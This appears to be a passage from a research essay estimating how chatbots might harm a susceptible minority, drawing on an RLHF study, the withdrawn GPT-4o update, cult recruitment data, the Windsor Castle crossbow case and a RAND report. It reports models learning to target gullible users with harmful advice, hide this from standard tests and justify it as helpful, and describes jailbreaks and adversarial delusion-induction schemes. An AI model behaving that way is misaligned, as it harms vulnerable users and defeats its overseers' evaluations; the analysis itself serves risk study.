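The researchers then made most of the therapy users sensible, so that they rated good advice highly and encouragement of harmful behaviour poorly. The profiles of the remaining, gameable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the sensible users seemed independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to give everyone else appropriate advice. When the researchers gave it two profiles that differed only in the user's character, it encouraged harmful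 behaviour in one user and helped the other.

The arithmetic resembles Herley's. Let *f* be the share of gameable users, *a* the number of points by which they prefer the harmful reply, and *b* the number of points by which everyone else prefers the good one. A model that has to treat everyone alike gets higher ratings from the harmful reply only if

*f* × *a* > (1 − *f*) × *b*.

If 2% of users are susceptible, giving everyone the harmful reply raises the average rating only if susceptible users like it more than 49 times as strongly as other users dislike it. On a scale from 1 to 10, their preference can't exceed 9 points, so the harmful reply would lower the average even if other users disliked it by only a fifth of a point. But if the model can tell users apart, it can give the harmful reply only to those who like it, which raises its ratings however small the group is. The group only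 has to be large enough to appear during training.

Feedback from the sensible majority of users does little to protect the susceptible minority. The majority's thumbs-down ratings train the model not to behave badly towards them, but it can still behave badly towards others.

#### Tests and remedies that partly failed

Williams and colleagues ran two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity on their models. Scores often hardly changed even when every user in training had been gameable, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. In these tests the model answers quiz questions, comments on a poem or finishes a sentence, and nothing in the prompts suggests that the user is gullible. A tester would have to include such a user to see the manipulative behaviour.

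The researchers also tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was getting better.

Another remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before the chatbot trained on them. This often helped but was not reliable. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead tried to talk users out of making one, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. In the therapy setting, the judge removed the most harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

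When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, a model trained with 10% gameable users nearly always justified the harmful advice it targeted at them as good for the user. The researchers caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these justifications may not be evidence of self-deception or a cover story.

#### What the simulation leaves open

The profiles described gameable users as gullible, but real users don't come with such a description. Williams and colleagues ran further experiments, in which half the users were gameable, to check whether the model depended on it. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than before. This may be because calling a user gullible had made the safety-trained model more careful with him at first.

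In the hardest version, both groups started with identical messages, so the model could identify gameable users only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others, so it still targeted gameable users, but not very accurately. If those rates stayed the same with 2% gameable users, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with other users, who would complain. The rates probably wouldn't stay the same, since those complaints would make the model more cautious. Targeting a very rare group without being noticed therefore seems to require a fairly clear cue, which real users might provide through a stored memory or months of confiding in the model.

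Model size is a smaller concern. The researchers also found that harmful behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, although they report this for the basic settings, not the 2% mixture. Those models are still small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at recognising susceptible users, but its safety training might also be harder to undo.

The simulated feedback is a more serious limitation. The researchers concede that it doesn't represent real users in general and argue only that some minority might plausibly behave this way. "Gameable" also doesn't mean susceptible. The therapy users already wanted to gamble or drink, and the model learned which of them would reward it for agreeing. Simulated users can't show whether the model changed what they would have done. Someone who loves flattery but ignores advice would be gameable without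 being susceptible, and the reverse would be true of someone who quietly follows bad advice and never rates anything.

The risk of a model learning to target susceptible people arises mainly when its ratings come from users, because the model then has information about the person whose approval it is trained to get. In Anthropic's study of Claude, real users gave higher ratings to conversations that might distort their beliefs. Developers have traditionally paid people to judge replies instead, and the model usually has no information about them, so it can learn to fool judges in general but not to pick out a susceptible one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), by Wen and colleagues, found with human evaluators that training on such judgments can make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right.

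Later work supports the general mechanism more than the targeting. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou trained small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. But the models were trained to please a whole audience, so the experiment didn't test whether they would single out a few of its members.

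### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A few months after Williams and colleagues published their paper, OpenAI made a mistake that resembled their experiment. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that, besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

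The update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The results of its standard pre-release tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update.

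This is good evidence that user ratings can contribute to sycophancy in a real product and that ordinary tests can miss it, but it isn't evidence of targeting. OpenAI describes a general change in the model's behavior, and people with no particular vulnerability quickly noticed it and posted examples. OpenAI also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but reports no evidence that it did so broadly. Targeting can't be ruled out, because the account doesn't compare how the model treated different kinds of users.

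The speed of the withdrawal is only partly reassuring. OpenAI found out within days because the flattery was so widespread that it became a public joke. If the model had flattered one user in 50, and only those who liked it, far fewer people would have complained. Even though the model flattered users widely, it could still have done most of its harm to a minority, since a person in a manic episode may act on praise that others find embarrassing.

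### Personas that users pass on

Susceptible users may also be reached by other users. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez describes chatbots, mostly GPT-4o, that took on the persona of an awakened being with a spiritual mission. Some of their users then posted "seeds", texts that other people can paste into a chatbot to produce a similar persona. Lopez collected 115 cases from public posts. In 35 of them, the user had started a project such as an online community, a website or a manifesto.

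The posts, seeds and projects are public, but the idea that the personas seek to spread, which the word "parasitic" might suggest, is conjecture. Lopez takes seriously the possibility that GPT-4o sometimes aimed to manipulate its user, but she also considers that it may only have been playing a mystic. Users helped write these conversations and sometimes started them with a seed from someone else, so it is often unclear who came up with what. Text can also spread without having a goal, as chain letters have for more than a century because they include requests to copy them.

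A seed may also work as a filter in Herley's sense. Most people who see a page of mystical instructions for waking up a chatbot will scroll past it, so those who try it have selected themselves without anyone having to look for them. Lopez's impression is that people with a history of mental illness, heavy use of psychedelics or cannabis, or an interest in mysticism were especially likely to be drawn in. That fits the idea of a susceptible minority, but she had no comparison group, and people with those interests may post more about them.

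We also can't tell from her cases how well the personas spread. If every ten people who adopt one lead five others to do the same, each new case eventually produces only one more on average, and the chain dies out. It would keep growing only if each adopter led, on average, more than one other person to adopt a persona. Estimating that average requires knowing how many people tried a seed and how many of them went on to share it, but Lopez could see only the people who posted.

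## What cult and extremist recruitment shows

In the 1970s, the sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church, whose followers regarded its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the Messiah. Many outsiders believed the movement had brainwashed them. Barker could count the people who refused to join as well as those who joined, whereas Lopez could see only the people who adopted a persona and posted about it. Barker's study is probably the best record of intense personal influence that failed with nearly everyone but still changed a few people's lives.

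### Barker's count

The Unification Church invited possible recruits to residential workshops, where they heard lectures and received a lot of attention. According to a review of Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie* in The Spectator (1984), the hosts never left a guest alone. In Liverpool, one of them told Barker that she had a beautiful nose.

In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011), Barker describes following more than 1,000 people who attended a workshop in the London area in 1979. Ninety per cent of them did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator reports that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later, though another account of her book *The Making of a Moonie* puts the joiners at 8%. The only source for the one-year mark is Wikipedia's article on the book, a weaker source, which says 5% were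 still full-time members.

Most people who met the movement never attended a workshop. According to Wikipedia, fewer than one in 200 of those who visited one of its centres were members two years later. If the 40 who stayed all came through workshops, at least 8,000 people must have visited a centre.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 workshop guests in the United States at about the same time. Of these, 71% dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Barker calls his results "remarkably similar" to hers.

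She concluded that the movement's techniques were neither irresistible nor irreversible. Her findings are good evidence that the movement could not convert just anyone, but they don't rule out a susceptible minority, because a technique that worked only on a few unusual people would produce the same numbers. Some of the movement's opponents thought 4% was remarkably high. They pointed out that only about 1% of the audience at the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies came forward, and that those people then went home to their jobs. But the workshop guests had already agreed to stay with the movement for a couple of days, so they were probably more interested than a stadium crowd.

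It is less clear that the joiners were unusual. Barker reports in *Religious Movements* (1986), a review of the research, that psychological tests gave little evidence that converts were abnormally weak. Galanter did find that those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the movement than those who dropped out late, although both groups held much the same beliefs and felt equally close to the movement. This suggests that a person's situation matters more than gullibility, but only about nine people joined (9% of 104).

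Joining doesn't prove manipulation either. Barker (2018) argues in *The Unification Church* that the movement offered young people something they felt, or could easily be led to feel, was missing from their lives, and that its religious teaching attracted many of them. Some of the 10% may simply have found what they were looking for.

The turnover also explains an argument Barker had with the public. When she said on the radio that there were fewer than 150 Moonies in Britain, many indignant listeners complained to the station, and the chair of an anti-cult group protested that he knew of hundreds who had joined. Both could be right, because a stable movement's membership is the number of people who join each year multiplied by their average stay in years. If 100 people joined every year and stayed for 18 months on average, membership would level off at 150, although 1,000 people would have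 joined within a decade. A chatbot could likewise strongly influence few people at any one time but many more over several years.

### Radical opinion and radical action

Joining a religious movement changes a person's life but doesn't necessarily involve doing anything to anyone else. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko study the further step to political violence. In *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), they propose a model with two separate pyramids and object to theories in which extreme ideas carry a person towards violence like a conveyor belt.

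McCauley and Moskalenko's opinion pyramid has people with no interest in a cause at the bottom, then sympathisers, then people who justify violence for the cause, and at the top people who feel personally obliged to take part in the violence. The action pyramid goes from people who do nothing to activists, who stay within the law, then radicals, who break it, and finally terrorists, who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high position in one doesn't imply a high position in the other. McCauley and Moskalenko say that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them. Many others take part in violence without having radical ideas first, for example out of love for a friend who is already involved, to gain status, or to escape personal problems.

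*QAnon* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2021) compares how many people hold a radical opinion with how many act on it. In repeated polls, about 3% of American Muslims agreed that jihad was a personal moral obligation. The paper puts this at 75,000 people, though 3% of the 2.15 million adults it mentions is 64,500. Fewer than 100 American Muslims were linked to terrorism from 2016 to 2018, or at most about one for every 650 who held the opinion.

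QAnon is a conspiracy theory about a secret ring of Satan-worshipping child abusers who control politics. In a December 2020 poll, 17% of American adults agreed with its central claim. Moskalenko and McCauley put this at 36 million people, which is probably too low, since 17% of the country's roughly 260 million adults is about 44 million. By late February 2021, 56 QAnon followers had committed an ideologically motivated crime, including those who broke into the Capitol. That is about one in 640,000 believers, based on the 36 million estimate.

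Both rates are uncertain. One of the polls of American Muslims had only 211 respondents, so 3% would be about six people. The QAnon count ended seven weeks after the Capitol riot, while investigators were still identifying people who had taken part. Surveys may also exaggerate how many people hold extreme views. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* attributes this partly to ambiguous questions, and notes that there were only 48 incidents of political violence in the United States in 2019. If many of the 36 million didn't mean what they told the pollster, there were fewer real believers and a larger share of them acted.

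The result also depends on definitions. In ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology*, McCauley writes that about 100,000 American Muslims think suicide attacks on civilians are sometimes or often justified, and that fewer than 1,000 are seen as security threats. This gives a ceiling of one in 100 rather than one in 650, because the article uses a different survey question and counts people whom officials worry about as well as those linked to terrorism.

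All these rates are for people who already hold an opinion. A threat model would need the rate for everyone who comes across propaganda online, which nobody seems to have measured well. Researchers rarely know how many people saw a given video or post. People who later became violent had usually seen a lot of other material too, and had friends who influenced them.

### From exposure to action

Even so, the figures are enough to show how the number of people changes between exposure and action. Suppose that 100 million people encounter an extreme idea in conversations with a chatbot, 1% of them become interested, and 1% of those become committed. These three numbers are invented, but the rates for the last step, from commitment to action, come from the two comparisons above.

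| Stage | Rate | People |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | | 100,000,000 |
| Interested | 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Committed | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| Act, at the rate for American Muslims who considered jihad a duty | 1 in 650 | 15 |
| Act, at the rate for QAnon believers | 1 in 640,000 | 0.016 |

With everything else in the table unchanged, the sequence ends in 15 people who act at one rate and almost certainly none at the other.

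Of the three rates, the one for action matters most because so little is known about it. Its small size doesn't make it more important, since doubling any of the three rates doubles the result. Chance alone would rarely move Barker's count of about 100 joiners among 1,000 workshop guests below 80 or above 120. If the rates for interest and commitment were each wrong by a factor of three, the result would be wrong by at most a factor of nine. The two rates for action differ by a factor of about 1,000. In the opening multiplication, this uncertainty is part of *e*, the chance of added harm, which should be even lower than these rates because some of these people would have acted anyway.

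The share of people who adopt a belief and the share of believers who act on it also depend on each other. Tens of millions of Americans agreed with a pollster that an evil ring controls politics, which committed them to nothing. Far fewer held the more demanding belief that violence was their personal duty, but a much larger share of them acted. Two cases can't establish a rule, but a chatbot that made an extreme idea popular might mostly add people who would never act on it, so it would be a mistake to apply the action rate of a small, dedicated group to a large new audience.

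### What a chatbot lacks

According to much of the research on terrorism, people move from opinion to action through the influence of others. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a study by Bartlett, Birdwell and King, who compared 58 terrorists inspired by al-Qaeda with 28 Muslims who had radical views but were not violent. Both groups distrusted their governments and felt excluded from society, but the terrorists had often also experienced peer pressure and a culture in which violence brought status. Other researchers found that most terrorists in their samples had joined through friends or family, and that the great majority of foreign fighters in Iraq had travelled there in small groups.

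The economist Laurence Iannaccone similarly argues in *The Market for Martyrs* that people who give their lives for a cause don't act spontaneously or alone. A group has to recruit them, shape their sacrifice and reward it with honour, and few groups can do this.

A chatbot is a poor substitute for a cult or extremist group. Its praise gives a user no standing among people he knows. It has no comrades for him to let down, and it won't come looking for him if he breaks a promise. The Unification Church gave its recruits a shared home and full-time work, and most of them still left.

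Bryan Caplan, another economist, disagreed with Iannaccone in a post on Econlib (2005). He thought there must be at least 100 sympathisers for every person willing to die for a cause. He argued that if nobody can gather even 100 people into a church that preaches suicide attacks, there is probably nobody willing to carry one out. In his view, such attacks are rare mainly because few people would volunteer, which is also why few groups look for volunteers.

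This disagreement affects how much difference a chatbot could make. If volunteers are scarce, a chatbot that replaced some of what a group does would have few people to influence. If the shortage is instead of groups that can recruit and encourage volunteers, a chatbot that did even part of that job could increase the number who act. The research on peer pressure fits Iannaccone's view better, but nobody has tested whether encouragement from a machine has the same effect.

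Some violent people don't need a group. McCauley and Moskalenko call one type of lone attacker "disconnected-disordered". These attackers have a grievance, few social ties, mental health problems (especially depression) and some experience with weapons, and they plan their attacks. They are rare, but a chatbot's inability to provide comrades wouldn't stop them.

### What a chatbot adds

A chatbot also has advantages over human recruiters. For each person who stayed for two years, the Unification Church had to feed, lecture and flatter 25 workshop guests. A chatbot can talk to all 25 at once, and its failed attempts cost almost nothing, so a low success rate matters little, as Herley's analysis of scammers would predict. It is also available at any hour and doesn't get tired of a subject that the user's friends no longer want to discuss.

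Isolation may also make people easier to manipulate. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that a group's norms have more power over members who have nobody else to turn to, and that losing social ties opens people to new ideas. The joiners Galanter studied had weak ties outside the group, and some of the heaviest users of chatbots may be in a similar position. A recruiter has to separate people from their families or find people who are already alone, but a lonely user may come to a chatbot unasked.

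Privacy is probably the biggest difference between cult recruitment and manipulation by a chatbot. Families usually noticed when somebody joined the Moonies, and anxious parents sometimes paid to have their adult children kidnapped back. A person can talk to a chatbot for months without anyone finding out. Groups can also restrain their members as well as incite them. Hizb ut-Tahrir, a radical Islamist organisation that McCauley and Moskalenko discuss, taught that the time for jihad had not yet come. A user alone with a chatbot has no group to restrain him, although the chatbot might tell him to wait.

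### The Windsor Castle case

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer stopped 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle. Chail was carrying a loaded crossbow and said he was there to kill the Queen. He had told an AI companion about his plan.

According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), Chail told a psychiatrist that he had formed the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre, in which British-led troops shot Indian civilians. He bought the crossbow on 9 November. On 2 December he joined Replika, an app for creating artificial companions, and made one called Sarai. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, an average of over 200 a day, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

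The chatbot's replies to Chail were inconsistent. On 5 December he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. When he wrote on 11 December that he would probably die, it answered that his purpose was to live. On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, and it reassured him that he could. Two days later he wrote that he would die the next day. It replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death.

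Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence thought the chatbot's replies to Chail might have made a difference. One said that Chail, who was lonely, depressed and suicidal, would have been particularly vulnerable to the encouragement the chatbot appeared to have given him. The other, whom the prosecution had instructed, thought its supportive replies might have reinforced his intentions.

Hilliard found that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas, and that this had begun in September at the earliest. He described Chail's belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot as a delusion, and gave weight to Chail's expectation of being reunited with Sarai after death. But he found that the idea of killing the Queen came before the illness and was not a product of it. He made no separate finding about how much the chatbot had contributed. He sentenced Chail to nine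 years in custody, with a further five years on licence, and ordered that he stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison.

Chail already had the idea and the weapon when he downloaded the chatbot app. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve in the last three weeks, but it may also have helped to stop him. He told the police that he gave himself up because he remembered its reply that his purpose was to live, and Hilliard accepted this. If this is right, one chatbot helped to move the same susceptible user both towards an attack and away from it, probably without either reply being designed to do so, and a threat model needs to include both effects.

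The case also shows how privacy can keep others from intervening. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai. His family thought he was leaving to train with the Royal Marines. A friend who knew what he had told the chatbot might have called the police, or at least his parents.

### How extremists use chatbots

There is little public evidence that organised extremists have recruited people with chatbots. *It's the Algorithm, Stupid*, a 2025 commentary by Matt Freear for the British defence research institute RUSI, mentions reports that Islamic State and other militant groups have explored AI. It also describes an experiment in which researchers got around chatbots' safeguards in half of the cases they tried and obtained material that included guidance on recruitment and attack strategies. The experiment shows that a determined user could extract such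 guidance from those systems, but not whether it would have worked on anyone.

In the commentary's clearest real case, a man used ChatGPT to help plan an attack on Donald Trump's hotel in Las Vegas. He was already on the way to acting, so the case provides little evidence about whether a chatbot can move someone from opinion to action.

Extremists' audiences may also dislike propaganda from a machine. When a media channel sympathetic to an Islamic State affiliate began using AI-generated newsreaders, some of the affiliate's supporters objected on ideological grounds. Freear suggests that people often need a human face to believe a message. He still worries about companion chatbots that adapt to a person's emotional state, and connects them with British prime minister Keir Starmer's warning that "loners and misfits" could be radicalised online. That worry is reasonable, but he gives no example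 of a group that has used a companion chatbot to radicalise people.

### Two ways to read a low conversion rate

Barker's numbers could be read as a warning about chatbots, since success with only 40 people in 1,000 was enough to keep a movement going. Even if ChatGPT converted only one in 100,000 of its weekly users to something harmful, that would be 12,000 people.

A sceptic could answer that, by McCauley and Moskalenko's numbers, almost none of those 12,000 would do anything violent. The expected number who would is 0.02 at the lower of the two action rates and 18 at the higher.

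The better reading depends on the harm. If the worry is that users will give up their friends, savings or treatment for a delusion, conversion is most of the harm, and the step from opinion to action hardly matters. Barker's figures are then the better guide, although a chatbot may do worse than a weekend of human company. If the worry is violence against others, the share of persuaded users who act matters most, and a large number of persuaded users is little evidence of danger by itself. Even a tiny expected number of attacks can be too high if one would be catastrophic, but that depends on what a single person can do.

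The gap between opinion and action also affects whom to watch. Moskalenko and McCauley argue that the authorities should concentrate on what people do, because policing opinions exaggerates the threat a hundredfold, wastes resources and creates new grievances. A company that treated every user with extreme views as a potential attacker would make the same mistake, and would wrongly suspect hundreds or hundreds of thousands of users for each real attacker. Chail, however, had gone beyond expressing an extreme opinion by telling the chatbot that he was an assassin, naming his target and asking about the timing.

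## Harms that need only a few people

Premise 5 is that some serious harms need only a few people. Some harms clearly do, while others need many, depending on how the harm grows as a chatbot influences more people.

Harm to users themselves grows with the number of people affected. If twice as many users stop taking medication they need, the harm roughly doubles, and even a single case matters.

An election is different, because manipulation doesn't change who wins unless it shifts enough votes to overcome the margin. In a state where six million people vote and the winner leads by one percentage point, a manipulator would have to switch more than 30,000 votes. Margins are occasionally tiny. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000, so 269 voters switching sides would have reversed the result. But nobody could have known beforehand that so few would be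 enough, or in which state. A susceptible minority scattered around the world would also include few voters in the deciding state.

An attack or an insider's betrayal may need only one person. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, and at least ten of the agents he exposed were executed. Ames did it for money, but his case shows how much damage one person with access to secrets can do.

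### The protests over GPT-4o

A campaign to keep an AI model in service needs far fewer people than winning an election does. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested online, and some wrote about the old model as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Even 0.1% of all weekly users at the time would be fewer than a million people. These users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model in February.

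A small, loyal group therefore won six months for a model that most users had stopped choosing. This doesn't show that they were susceptible to manipulation. OpenAI said that some subscribers needed time to move their creative work to another model and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. There is also no evidence that the model organised the protests, but users who become attached to a model will defend it without being organised. If a developer had to withdraw a model because it was harming people, some of the people harmed might campaign to keep it. The outcome in February suggests that a determined developer can ignore such a campaign, at least when few customers are involved.

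### The chance of at least one act

For a harm that needs only one person, the useful number is the chance that at least one person acts. Let *N* now be the number of susceptible people an influence reaches, rather than all users, and let *q* be the chance that it leads any one of them to commit the act. Each person refrains with a probability of 1 − *q*. If they act independently of one another, all of them refrain with a probability of (1 − *q*) multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance of at least one act is therefore

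1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ.

The table shows the result for 500,000 susceptible people, and for half as many.

| *q* | Expected acts among 500,000 | Chance of at least one | Chance among 250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 0.05 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 | 39% | 22% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | 99% | 92% |

No experiment would detect a rate of one in a million, yet that rate gives a 39% chance of at least one act. At one in 100,000, at least one act is almost certain. Protecting half of the susceptible people would then halve the expected number of acts but hardly change the chance that at least one occurs.

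Nobody has measured *q*. The nearest available figure is the rate of ideologically motivated crime among QAnon believers, about one in 640,000, which would give a 54% chance. But that rate is for people who already held the belief, and some of them would have broken the law without any further influence. If *q* is one in 100 million, the chance is 0.5%. Planners can use the formula to work out how rare the response would have to be before they could ignore it, but they would need to measure *q* to know whether it is that rare.

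The formula also counts every attempt, and many attempts fail, as Chail's did. If only one act in 20 caused grave harm, the 99% in the last row would become a 22% chance of at least one grave harm.

### One model, many users

The assumption of independence is doubtful for users of one chatbot, because a single change to the model reaches all of them at once, as with the sycophantic update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The assumption would be reasonable if each of the 500,000 people had met a different recruiter.

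Suppose that nine updates in ten do no harm and the tenth raises *q* to one in 100,000. The average *q* is then one in a million, so the expected number of acts per update is still 0.5. But the chance of at least one act falls from 39% to about 10%, because nine updates in ten cause none.

However, several acts become much more likely. If people acted independently, each with a one-in-a-million chance of acting, the chance of five or more acts would be about one in 5,800. With the occasional bad update, it is about one in 18. A shared model can therefore make harm less frequent but more likely to come in clusters. Clusters are harder for police and hospitals to handle, but easier for a developer to notice and trace to a particular release.

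### Lawsuits over violence against others

404 Media, a technology news site, reports that people have sued the makers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, alleging that these products assisted or encouraged suicides, murders, mass shootings and harassment. The complaints give only one side's account.

In August 2025, a 56-year-old man in Connecticut killed his mother and then himself. According to the HSToday article *AI-Induced Psychosis*, ChatGPT had agreed that his mother was trying to poison him and told him his vigilance was "fully justified". He also had a history of alcoholism and other mental health problems. The mother's estate sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoia and directed it at her.

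The family of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI in May 2026. HSToday, citing a news report about the suit, says the gunman planned the attack with ChatGPT, which advised him on how to attract more media attention. If this is true, ChatGPT failed seriously, mainly by not refusing to help. But the account doesn't show that ChatGPT influenced his decision to attack, so it has little to do with susceptibility.

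A third case would matter most for premise 5. HSToday relays a report that Google's Gemini nearly led a Florida man to carry out a mass attack at Miami International Airport and then encouraged him to end his life. If Gemini supplied the idea for the attack, the case would differ from that of Chail, who had formed his plan months before he downloaded Replika.

Both suits against OpenAI are recent, and American civil cases often take years to reach trial. A court might also resolve such a case without deciding what the chatbot caused. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that in an earlier suit over a user's own death, Character.AI argued that its chatbot's comments were protected speech under the US Constitution, a defence that can succeed or fail regardless of the comments' effect.

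A few terrible cases can't provide an estimate of *q* either. The world's homicide rate is between five and six per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users killed at that rate, they would commit more than 60,000 homicides a year, and some of the killers would have talked to it about their plans or their victims even if it had no influence on anyone. Users may well be less violent than average, but such cases would be unsurprising even at a much lower rate. The conversations are better evidence than the number of cases, because they can show whether an intention appeared or hardened while the person was talking to the chatbot.

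### RAND's assessment

*Manipulating Minds* (2025), a RAND report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, examines whether chatbots that induce or amplify delusions could threaten American national security. It is the most direct analysis of premise 5 by security specialists.

The researchers collected publicly known cases in which someone's psychosis had begun or worsened during extended use of a chatbot. Accounts of the report differ on the number. The Iranian news agency Mehr News gives 43 in *روانپریشی ناشی از چتباتها چیست؛ چه افرادی آسیبپذیرتر اند*, and Kiplinger gives 49 in *A Scary Emerging AI Threat*. Either number is too small to show how common such cases are.

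Mehr News says the cases came mainly from press reports and databases of AI incidents. Journalists prefer dramatic stories, so the collection probably overrepresents deaths. Even so, most of the cases weren't fatal. People stopped taking medication, withdrew from others, seemed to change in personality or were admitted to psychiatric hospitals. More than half of the cases involved an earlier mental health problem, and most followed long, repeated conversations rather than brief use.

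RAND also modeled how widespread the problem could be. According to Mehr News, the model's factors include how many people use language models regularly, what share of them are vulnerable, how long and intensively they use the models, and how likely they are to enter a loop of reinforced delusion. This is much the same multiplication as *N* × *s* × *r* × *e*, and here too the later factors are mostly guesses. RAND offers the model as a way to see which factors matter rather than as a forecast.

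The report considers three scenarios. In the first, which it calls epistemic drift, a chatbot accidentally reinforces delusions. In the second, weaponization, an adversary tries to cause them. The third involves a severely misaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system with broad human-level abilities or better.

Drift could matter to national security simply by affecting enough people. HSToday describes an extreme example, in which a population is deluded into destroying another group, as in the Rwandan genocide, but considers it unlikely. A small rise in suicides, homicides and other violence is more plausible, and over many years it would do serious harm in a country as large as the United States. Because this harm is the sum of harms to individuals, it supports premise 3 more than premise 5.

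*Manipulating Minds* concludes that the most plausible cases of drift will probably be limited in scale and won't be concentrated among people whose positions let them affect national security. Later clinical evidence fits this, since it points to younger people, who seldom hold such positions. Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) reports that in Bergson and colleagues' study of patients in Tennessee, the 28 people whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use were younger than the comparison groups.

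Some susceptible users have access to secrets. Jack Teixeira, who posted classified American military documents online, was 21 when the FBI arrested him in 2023. No chatbot was involved, but his case shows that people in sensitive positions can be junior.

### Susceptibility and position in one person

An insider's act requires one person to be both susceptible and in the right position. Most susceptible people have no access to secrets, control rooms or important officials, so an attacker who needs an insider has far fewer people to influence than the 500,000 in the table.

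Roughly four million Americans hold security clearances. If 0.07% of them showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, the rate OpenAI estimated for its users, that would be 2,800 people. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of committing a serious act because of a chatbot, the chance of at least one such act would be 2.8%, compared with 99% for a group of 500,000 people with the same individual odds. If vetting and medical checks had removed nine in ten of the 2,800 from sensitive work, the chance would be about 0.3%.

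Both numbers are illustrations, but they show how much weaker premise 5 is when an act requires a particular position. The premise is not weakened for an attack that anyone can attempt with an ordinary weapon in a public place, so a threat model should use a much smaller *N* for sabotage of a power station than for an attack on a crowd.

HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security* summarises RAND's conclusion as saying that the most likely near-term risks are unlikely to affect people in critical roles. That is a stronger claim than RAND's "not concentrated", which means only that such people won't be affected more often than others. By the calculation above, if they were affected as often as everyone else, 2,800 people in critical roles would still be affected.

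### Deliberate searches

A deliberate actor can look for susceptible people who are in the right position, whereas the discussion so far assumes that they are there only by chance. *Manipulating Minds* treats weaponization and misaligned AGI as more worrying than drift because either could be aimed at chosen individuals or groups.

HSToday describes how an adversary might target a single intelligence officer by cutting him off from other people, filling his social media feed with conspiracy theories and getting him to use AI more and more. Kiplinger adds that the adversary might install tampered AI software on the officer's devices, or create hundreds of fake websites, hoping that a model will learn from them to encourage delusions.

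Poisoned training data affects everyone who uses the model, so it is a poor way to target one officer and is likely to attract attention. Tampering with his devices is precise, but an adversary who controls his phone can already listen to him and may have little need to make him delusional. Inducing a delusion would be useful mainly if the adversary wanted the officer to do something only he could do, such as enter a secure building.

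Someone chosen for his position will usually be healthy, which makes the adversary's task harder. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) describes a typology by the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors, in which a chatbot can be a delusion's catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. An adversary with a healthy target needs a catalyst, which can start a delusion in someone who had none. The Tennessee records suggest that this is rare. The chatbot was usually an amplifier, which is useful to an adversary only if the target already has delusions.

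RAND also points to limits on what an adversary could achieve. According to Kiplinger, it says the leading AI companies would probably notice such a campaign quickly, many people aren't susceptible to delusions, and it is hard to turn a belief into an action. With blackmail or bribery, an adversary can tell the target what to do, whereas a deluded officer might stop taking medication or avoid his colleagues, neither of which gives the adversary any secrets. He might also confess or attack the wrong person.

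The risk of discovery limits a search more than it may seem. Suppose that an adversary approaches people one at a time. Each of them complies with probability *p*, exposes the whole campaign with probability *d*, or does neither. If there are enough people to try, the chance that someone complies before anyone exposes the campaign is

*p* ÷ (*p* + *d*).

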